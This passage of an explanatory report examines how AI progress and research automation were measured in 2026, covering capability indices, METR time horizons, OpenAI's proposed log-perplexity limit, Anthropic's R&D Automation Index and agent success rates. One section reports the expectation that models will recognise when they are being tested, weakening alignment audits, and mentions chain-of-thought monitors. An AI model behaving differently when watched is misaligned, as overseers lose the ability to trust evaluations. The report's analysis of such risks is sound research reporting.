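The scores in the September card allow a rough check of these rates. Mythos 5.1 came about twelve weeks after Mythos 5 and scored 2.5 points higher. In twelve weeks, Anthropic's models would have gained 3.6 points at 15.5 points a year, 6.6 at 28.8, and 15.5 at 67.4. The observed gain is closest to the old rate and makes the highest one very implausible. The margins of error are too wide to rule out 28.8, and Mythos 5.1 may not be the strongest model Anthropic had by then.

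### Naam's objection and the missing models

The public index may show no jump. Soon after the release, the technology writer Ramez Naam converted Mythos Preview's AECI score to Epoch's public scale and got a much less striking result. His figure is rough, because he used Claude Opus for the conversion and at least one older model's score on his graph doesn't match the published one. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the faster trend that began in 2024. Epoch had not published an official score when Todd wrote.

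There are at least two ways to reconcile this with Anthropic's chart. The company may have improved its models more on the tests it follows internally than on public ones. Or its internal tests may include more that are hard enough to separate the strongest models, in which case the public index would understate the jump. Outsiders can't tell which, because most of the benchmarks are private.

Mowshowitz's objection that public trends leave out unreleased models applies here too. The Mythos 5.1 card mentions two such models from Anthropic's August risk report, called only Model 1 and Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release. If they are much stronger than anything on the chart, the public trend lags the true one. But their existence doesn't show that development has sped up, because a lab that always held back its best model for six months would produce a public trend with the same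 slope, six months late. The slopes would differ only if the lag between internal use and release changed.

Anthropic, which has access to its unreleased models, reported in the same card that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It redacted many of those measures and concedes that they lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration.

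### Task length as a measure

METR's time horizon is measured in units of time, which are much easier to interpret than index points. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs each model on the same tasks and records how often it succeeds. Models fail more often on longer tasks. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours might complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. These task lengths are how long a skilled person would need, and the model may take far less time.

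METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons grow roughly exponentially, so the natural measure of speed is the doubling time. An acceleration factor is the earlier doubling time divided by the later one.

The estimated doubling time for task horizons depends on where the trend starts. METR's January estimates were 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute (for METR's stricter 80% horizon), the AI Futures Project and Anthropic are all close to four months, or about eightfold growth a year.

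Individual horizons are even less certain than the trend. On METR's older set of tasks, the data that Epoch AI used give Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225. The top of that range is about three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about ten months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. Modelling choices also affect the estimates. When METR corrected its method in March 2026, the values for recent models fell by up to 20%, which is about a month of progress at the same rate.

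Frontier models then began to complete too many of the tasks for METR to measure their horizons reliably. The curve can only locate a model's 50% point if the set contains enough tasks that the model fails. METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 but could only say "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Mythos Preview, and it warned in May that its tasks can't support reliable measurements above 16 hours. In June it described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. By early September it had not published a newer horizon or a replacement set of tasks. Creating longer tasks is expensive because it requires paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes.

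A model's time horizon can be predicted from its index score instead of measured directly. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch, converts AECI scores from Anthropic's chart to task lengths using the past relationship between the two measures. This gives figures for models that METR can't measure precisely, but they aren't independent evidence of a jump, because any error in the AECI carries over to the predicted horizon. The past relationship also may not hold for models stronger than those used to establish it.

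Anthropic reached the same ceiling with its own research tasks, which once helped it rule out dangerous levels of ability. The company reports that Opus 5 passed the highest human thresholds on all but two of them. On a task to speed up low-level code, for example, the model achieved a 449-fold speed-up, while the threshold for 40 hours of human effort was 300-fold. The company no longer ran the tasks for Mythos 5.1.

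### What the scores leave out

The measures on which Epoch found acceleration lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning, and labs have tried to improve their models at both. Progress on work that is harder to check may have been slower.

METR found a similar imbalance when it tested Mythos 5.1 before release, in an assessment that Anthropic reproduces in the system card. The model did markedly better than Opus 5 on a version of a popular competition to train a small language model quickly. But it fell short of experts on two tasks that require more judgement, an open-ended research task and the evaluation of conceptual arguments. METR suspects that much of AI R&D resembles these two tasks, because feedback on real research is often sparse and expensive. It also thinks it plausible that training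 had specifically prepared the model for tasks like the competition. If so, the high score still reflects a real skill but is weaker evidence of how well the model would do the rest of a researcher's job.

Even a test drawn from real work can miss a difference that users notice. In Anthropic's CoBench, a model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic had the impression that it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. This may be because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations during the test.

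Benchmark authors also respond to what models can do, which is why *General capability* calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous" to the models. They tend to drop tasks that every model can already solve and write new ones just beyond the current best model's ability. An index built from their tests therefore measures progress in the direction that labs and benchmark authors have jointly set. Anthropic built the AECI only from benchmarks it regularly follows, to avoid choosing them to suit a result, but it acknowledges that this is also a form of selection.

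None of these scores can identify the cause of a speed-up, since better algorithms, a larger training run and automated research could all produce the same acceleration in scores. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for the cause by interviewing the people behind the advances, and concluded that they had worked without significant help from AI. It describes this as its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details of the research are sensitive. Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

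A model's score also reflects the tools its developers had while building it. Any acceleration from using Mythos Preview inside Anthropic would therefore show up in later models. Opus 4.7 was a poor test of this because it was released only nine days after Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 is a better test, and its score shows no further acceleration. AI may still have contributed substantially. Anthropic believes that internal use of recent models has been key to maintaining the current rate of progress, which implies that progress would otherwise have slowed. Testing that belief would require knowing how fast the same staff would have advanced without the models, which benchmark trends don't show.

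## Prediction loss as a shared measure

Benchmark scores describe finished models, and every benchmark eventually becomes too easy to be useful. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that labs also compare a measure from an earlier stage, the average error a model makes when predicting text after pretraining. Researchers call this log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or simply loss. OpenAI has tracked its own pretraining this way for years and published some of the values with the proposal. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of loss that none of them will go below until they can monitor the resulting models better.

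### How log-perplexity works

Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity uses only the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. For a test text of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*(actual token, given the tokens before it)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, and lower values of both are better. *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation*, a set of study notes, gives the example of a model that assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three words of "the dog barks". The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61, which average 1.17, so the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely words.

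Converting OpenAI's scores this way requires knowing the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms are standard for training loss, and the preprint *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) defines perplexity with the matching exponential function. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means about 2.7 choices per token and 0.76 means about 2.1. In base 2, the same scores would mean about 2.0 and 1.7 choices.

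These differences look tiny because the average includes many tokens that any good model predicts almost perfectly, such as closing brackets in code. Suppose a model gives 95% probability to each of 80 easy tokens and 2% to each of 20 hard ones. Raising the 2% to 3% lowers the model's log-perplexity from 0.82 to 0.74, about the same drop that OpenAI reports between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### OpenAI's published scores

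OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its internal code, kept out of their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI now relies on it most to judge pretraining. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor measure of their general ability.

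| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent choices per token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing (chain of thought) |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | about 2.2 or less | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
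| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further abilities that he cannot name in advance |

The decline was very uneven. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. They improved substantially between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and improved further with OpenAI's next internal model.

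This timing conflicts with the benchmark record. Epoch's index sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining scores were barely moving, and kept rising at about the same rate in 2026, when those scores improved steeply. The acceleration therefore appears almost two years later in prediction loss than in the index. Reasoning models probably explain most of the 2024 discrepancy, because their gains came from training done after pretraining. The 2026 discrepancy is harder to explain. Better pretraining may have made up for smaller gains elsewhere, or the index may have too few hard tests to show the improvement.

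Pachocki attributes the steep improvement of 2026 less to automation than to long-term research and compute, but adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

### The case for common limits

Pachocki had called for restraint on 6 September in an essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wanted voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry had safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). The November proposal gives labs a number they could tie a slowdown to.

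He starts from the claim that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining. Later training mostly draws out abilities a model already has, and nobody can tell beforehand what those will be. Limits based on specific abilities therefore cover only those somebody thought to test. Prediction loss tracks the underlying improvement, whether people or AI systems produced it. It has also stayed usable across generations of models, while GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era.

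Loss is also practical because developers can track it during a training run, so a lab could stop before the model crossed an agreed limit. By contrast, developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

The urgency comes from OpenAI's experience with mathematics. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and when it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing ones began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. Deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. His OpenAI colleague Boaz Barak, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes the danger as a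 loop in which clever ideas lower the loss and models with a lower loss are better at finding clever ideas.

Pachocki also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration in pretraining safe. He expects current alignment audits to become less reliable as models get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. He therefore wants an industry standard that sets a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and a concrete safety milestone that developers must reach before exceeding it. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. By the time anyone first uses these models, developers would also have agreed methods in place for evaluating them and attacking the safety arguments for them.

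Pachocki gave no value or date for the first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not settle on a milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Mathematics is also weaker evidence for the limits than it first appears. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused the breakthrough, since OpenAI was improving many things at once. A better test would be to take base models (models straight from pretraining) with different losses, give them the same later training, and compare their results on the same problems.

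Even if the causal claim is right, nobody can tell from the score which ability will come next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of frontier AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, and Pachocki says much the same. Pachocki sees this as a reason for caution at 0.70. It also means that nobody can currently show whether 0.70 would be too strict a limit or too lax.

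### Comparing scores between models and labs

Pachocki concedes that different test texts and training data make scores hard to compare across labs. A model trained mostly on prose may predict code badly without being less capable in general. Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also make scores hard to compare. Suppose one lab's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and another's splits it into 200. If the first lab's model has a loss of 0.80 per token and the second's has a loss of 1.00, both have a total loss of 200 on the file. The two models predicted the file equally well, but the first looks better because its loss per token is lower.

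Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests bits per byte as a possible remedy. This measure divides the total loss by the file's length in bytes and converts it to base 2, which gives about 0.29 for both models in the example. The labs would still need a common test text. OpenAI's internal code is an awkward choice because other labs would need OpenAI's permission to use it.

Tokenizers may even affect comparisons within OpenAI's series. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Without a correction, the later models would look worse than they are, and some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 would be due to the new tokenizer. The change wouldn't explain the drop in 2026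 unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the chart's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who relays this concern, doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits having little held-out data. A small test text makes any single score less reliable, but it matters less for comparisons between models because they all predict the same tokens. A more serious possibility is that the test was easier for newer models because they had trained on similar material, such as later versions of the same code. Scores on several unrelated texts would help show whether the steep drop is real.

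### Better prediction and better performance

A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* shows mathematically that choosing the model with the lower perplexity sometimes means choosing the less accurate one, because perplexity penalises confident mistakes heavily. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, attributes the paper to researchers at Google DeepMind.

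Suppose a model's top choice is right on nine tokens out of ten, each time with a probability of 90%, but the model gives the correct tenth token a probability of only 0.1%. Its log-perplexity is 0.79. A less confident model is right on only seven, with a probability of 60% each, and gives the correct token 30% on the other three. Its log-perplexity is 0.72, which is better because lower is better, even though it makes three times as many mistakes. Log-perplexity and accuracy can therefore disagree, but this example doesn't show that they do for frontier models.

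Pachocki values perplexity because past improvements in it came with new abilities, though he admits that it does not correspond to any task people care about.

The measure also leaves out progress after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz concludes from this and the flat stretch in the chart that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. If labs had agreed in 2023 only not to go much below GPT-4's loss, the limit would have done little to restrain that progress. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal are therefore essential. One candidate is METR's time horizon, which measures finished systems. Cornelißen reports that METR estimated in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

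### The unknown floor

Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model could not always predict what name a programmer would choose for a variable. The loss that would remain with the best possible predictions is called the floor. Only the loss above the floor can be reduced, so the significance of a given improvement depends on where the floor is, and nobody knows that for OpenAI's code.

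The table shows the share of the reducible loss that each of three steps would remove under two assumed floors. For example, with a floor of 0.60, the step from 0.76 to 0.70 would cut the reducible loss from 0.16 to 0.10, a reduction of 37.5%.

| Change in log-perplexity | Reducible loss removed if the floor is 0.60 | Reducible loss removed if the floor is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4) | 21% | 12% |
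| 0.76 to 0.70 | 37.5% | 13% |
| 0.70 to 0.64 | 60% | 15% |

Going from 0.76 to 0.70 is about as big a step as going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 if the lower floor is right, and nearly twice as big if the higher one is. Pachocki expects scores to improve more slowly near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, an outsider could mistake the slower improvement in scores for a slowdown in AI progress, and evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger leaps. But the share of reducible loss removed does not measure ability, so even if we knew the floor, we could not tell how much more capable a model at 0.70 would be.

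### Replies and figures from other labs

Two METR staff members welcomed the publication in comments that Mowshowitz collected. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure perplexity is the right metric for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone. Much of the acceleration in AI R&D seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A lab could keep improving its models through better algorithms under a cap on compute, but a cap on loss would also restrict those gains in pretraining.

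Mowshowitz wants every frontier lab to publish its scores, even if outsiders can't yet compare them. At first he cares most about how each lab's models change relative to their predecessors. Measuring that requires only that the lab keep its own test and tokenizer fixed, and it would be enough to detect an acceleration inside one company. For a common limit, labs would also have to know that they were all stopping at the same point.

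Microsoft has published one directly comparable figure. Suleyman reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the text and already used the same tokenizer. Suleyman called this access a special case and said other comparisons would need different test sets.

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published comparable scores by late November. Anthropic has said it prefers evaluations of capabilities, but Mowshowitz complains that it has not named a specific alternative metric. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contains equivalent figures, though he has no inside information. Anthropic may also have legal reasons not to publish. It recently sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz notes that the quiet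 period, which restricts what it can say, lasts until 14 December. Publishing the scores could invite lawsuits over their absence from the prospectus.

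## Work records: how much research AI does

Prediction loss tracks how good a model is, but not who improved it. Better evidence on that comes from a lab's internal records, such as messages, documents, code changes and agents' logs. In September 2026 Anthropic used its own records to estimate how much of its AI R&D is done by Claude, and called the result the R&D Automation Index. OpenAI publishes success rates for the research tasks its staff give to agents, and several companies count the code that AI writes.

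### Epoch's task list and scale

Anthropic took the scale for its index from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026). The paper's premise is that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as compute or the length of tasks, because nobody has a good measure of how close AI is to doing AI research. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks. The closest job in O\*NET to a frontier researcher is computer and information research scientist, but the tasks listed for that job are very broad. One of them, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

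Epoch therefore compiled its own list of more than 60 tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy and keeping the service to users reliable. Epoch split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic calls these levels AL0 to AL5. The table illustrates them with examples, which are not Epoch's, of finding out why a training run has gone wrong.

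| Level | AI's part in the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | None | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault alone |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional help with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script to plot the run's data, and the engineer checks it and makes the diagnosis |
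| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | The engineer names three possible causes, AI tests each, and the engineer decides what to try next |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks why the run failed, and AI investigates and proposes a fix for approval |
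| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the fault, finds the cause, repairs it and restarts the run |

The scale describes who does what, not how many hours people save. At AL4, an engineer might approve the fix after five minutes or spend a day correcting it.

Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, so a list of human tasks would miss what mattered. Some tasks might disappear. For instance, AI systems may not need to write each other summary memos if they can communicate in other ways.

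### How Anthropic builds the index

Anthropic started from records of real work, including Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 records, according to its September post on the measurements. It grouped the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, with 378 at the lowest level, an average of about 40 tasks each. Claude researched how the work in the nodes was done, and a separate Claude grader rated it from AL0 to AL5. The index is the distribution of work across these six levels.

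To report what percentage of its work AI leads, a lab also has to decide how much each piece of work counts. Suppose a lab does only three kinds of work each month: fixing small bugs (900 tasks, 450 hours), designing experiments (90 tasks, 900 hours) and choosing training methods (10 tasks, 450 hours). If AI leads only the bug fixing, it leads 90% of the tasks, 33% of the kinds of work and 25% of the hours. Two labs that work in identical ways could therefore publish very different percentages, and readers would need to know how each lab weighted its work to compare them.

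The records probably overstate how much of the research AI does. An agent logs each step it takes, while a researcher who works out on the walk home what was wrong with an experiment may leave one line in a chat, or nothing. People also send AI-written text under their own names, which biases the records somewhat the other way. A constant bias would distort the level of the index more than its trend. But the volume of agent logs grew enormously during 2026, so the bias towards AI may have grown too.

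Using Claude as the grader adds another uncertainty. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists. The risk is greatest at the boundary between AL3 and AL4, because most of Anthropic's work is close to it. With 26% of the work at AL4 and more than 90% at AL3 or above, at least 64% is at AL3. If a slightly more generous grader rated a tenth of that work one level higher, the AL4 share would rise from 26% to more than 32%. Having people rate a random sample of the same nodes, without seeing Claude's ratings, would show how often they disagree with Claude.

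*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chart goes back to August 2025, almost a year before July 2026, the month the tasks came from. The July list fits earlier months less well because it omits work that staff had given up by then and includes work that nobody did until agents made it practical. Rating February 2026 on tasks from that month could therefore give a different trend.

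### What the index showed

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

News reports differ slightly on the starting point. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, puts the share at 1% in March, while Ghaffary describes it as effectively nothing at the start of the year. Anthropic's baseline is February, and a 1% share a month later is compatible with it. Ghaffary also writes that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also" collaborates on about 90%, which sounds like two separate amounts, but the 90% includes the 26%.

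Steady progress, as well as a sudden change, could produce an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months, because the AL4 share counts only work that has crossed a threshold. Suppose the degree of automation varies across a lab's work in a bell curve, and the whole curve moves up at a constant speed. If 1% of the work is above the threshold in February and 26% in August, about 7% would be above it in May and 85% the following February. The bell curve is an assumption, but any measure of this type is likely to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A very fast rise in the index over the winter would therefore not prove that automation had sped up.

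The absence of AL5 ratings depends partly on how strictly one defines the level. Epoch allows "little or no" human involvement. Anthropic's description, as Mint reports it, requires AI to identify the problem, decide what work is needed, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without people. An agent that handled everything after a person pointed out the problem might reach AL5 on Epoch's wording but not on Anthropic's. A whole area of work can also be rated below AL5 even if AI already does some tasks in it alone.

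Anthropic says it will publish its measurements regularly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic calls for more transparency as AI begins to build itself* quotes the company as wanting to minimise the gap between what labs know and what the public knows. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still cited the August value in a letter to the prime minister on 30 November, which Inc. Russia summarises. The institute based the letter partly on data from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Inc. Russia notes that many of the statistics are the developers' own estimates. AISI plans to draft voluntary industry standards that cover transparency about automated research.

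### How new work changes the share

The index can rise without AI replacing any human work. Suppose a lab's staff keep doing the same 100 tasks a month while agents take on 35 new ones that nobody had time for before. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%. The share is the same in a lab where staff used to do all 135 tasks and agents have taken over 35 of them. Staff in the second lab have time for other work, while staff in the first are as busy as before and may have 35 more results to check.

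Economists face the same problem with price indices, because people change what they buy. One solution is to fix a basket of goods and track its price. An automation index could fix a list of tasks from, say, February 2026 and re-rate it every few months. On such a list, AI's share would still be zero in the lab that only added work and 26% in the lab that handed existing work to AI. The list would go out of date, so a lab would ideally publish AI's share of both the fixed list and its current work.

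Rating groups of tasks gives some protection against volume. If each group has a fixed weight, a thousand extra bug fixes don't change the result as long as bug fixing was already on the list, though new kinds of work still do. Anthropic's 800 fixes for one class of error could count as a large share of the month's tasks if tasks are counted individually, or as a small part of one group if groups are rated.

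### Counting code

Labs were publishing a simpler measure, the share of new code that AI writes, long before the index. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

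The share of code written by AI is easy to misreport. Two outlets covering the same Anthropic essay gave different figures in their headlines. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and The Decoder's was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The share depends on whether the total includes throwaway scripts, automatically generated files and code that an engineer rewrote after AI drafted it.

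Code share also overstates AI's contribution when AI writes longer code. If a person solves one problem in 100 lines and an agent solves an equally hard one in 500, each has solved half the problems, but AI has written 83% of the code. The measure also doesn't distinguish between levels of automation. If an engineer dictates every function to an agent, AI writes all the code, but the work is only at AL3. This helps explain how Claude could write over 80% of Anthropic's code in May but lead only 26% of its research and engineering three months later.

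Output per engineer has grown even faster. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If an engineer's output rose from 1 unit to 8 and Claude wrote 80% of the new total, people wrote 1.6 units, which is more than an engineer's entire earlier output. On those figures, nearly all of Claude's code was in addition to what people used to write. This result depends heavily on Claude's exact share. At 90%, people would have written 0.8 units, and AI would have replaced at least some of their earlier coding. This is only a rough check because the two measures cover slightly different periods.

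An eightfold increase in code doesn't mean an eightfold increase in progress, because lines differ in value and some merged code only repairs earlier merged code. Quality may also have changed as the volume grew. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by June 2026. The extra lines of late 2025 were therefore worth less on average than the code they were added to, and some of them probably created work for later months.

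Outsiders can count some AI-written code. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. This measures how widely programmers use the product, but it is very little evidence about research in private codebases.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI publicly set a target of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the target. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

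The definition doesn't state how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up published on 18 November with the same main title, provides data on both. It estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own, grouped by how long a person would need. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

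These rates look low for a system that can handle several days of work. If a project consists of three pieces of four to eight hours each, and an agent has an independent 35% chance of completing each piece alone, it will finish the whole project unaided about 4% of the time. With a researcher correcting it after each piece, it might finish most of these projects. The intern claim is therefore compatible with the success rates, but only because "under human direction" allows for a great deal of help.

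The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI's summary with two reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of task | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
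| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

Success rates also varied across broader categories of tasks. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of infrastructure tasks between August and October.

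Such large differences make the average sensitive to which tasks researchers delegate. If half of the tasks were monitoring runs and half were writing inference code, agents would complete 52% of them. If researchers learned from experience and shifted to 80% monitoring and 20% inference code, the rate would rise to 68% with the same model. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement. Changes in delegation could also hide some of the models' progress, since people who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks. Running each new model on a fixed sample of old tasks would separate model progress from changes in delegation.

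The rates also depend on whether people notice failures. TechRadar reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. If a researcher finds such a mistake a week later, the task may already be recorded as a success.

OpenAI also records how much its researchers use agents. By October there were 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, where one agent workday is eight hours of continuous operation. That was 11 times the May figure, according to Infobae. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's use came to $2,400 a day, and use at the 90th percentile came to $23,000. According to Inc. Russia's summary of AISI's letter, the agents' use in September cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares, at list prices. These figures measure inputs to research rather than its results.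 An agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as many workdays to the total as one that succeeds. The list price is also what a customer would pay, which may be well above OpenAI's own cost.

In September OpenAI cautioned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with measures like these, because research has many other bottlenecks. Its results so far are consistent with that. On its internal version of Epoch's capabilities index, OpenAI's frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Epoch estimates 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. Agent time per researcher grew 11-fold within a few months of OpenAI's measurement period, but capability over the whole period rose only slightly faster than the field's longer trend. An average over more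 than a year could easily hide a recent speed-up, though, and models that benefited from October's agents may not have been finished by November.

### Who had the ideas

Counting tasks gives a decision about how to train the next model the same weight as a bug fix, although the decision may matter more than a thousand bug fixes. OpenAI therefore also asked its researchers to say who had come up with the core ideas behind two recent models.

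For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named, and models helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

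This evidence is thin because it consists of a few people's recollections, and people may forget which suggestions came from a chatbot. But the change appeared in pretraining, where Pachocki expects AI to begin making discoveries as soon as 2027. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would stay better at generating ideas for long. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, also describes AI systems proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

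### Tests without human help

Work records show what people and AI do together, so they can't show how much the AI would achieve alone. Two independent tests examined this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. The original authors were well placed to judge because they knew their questions far better than an outside reviewer would, but two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

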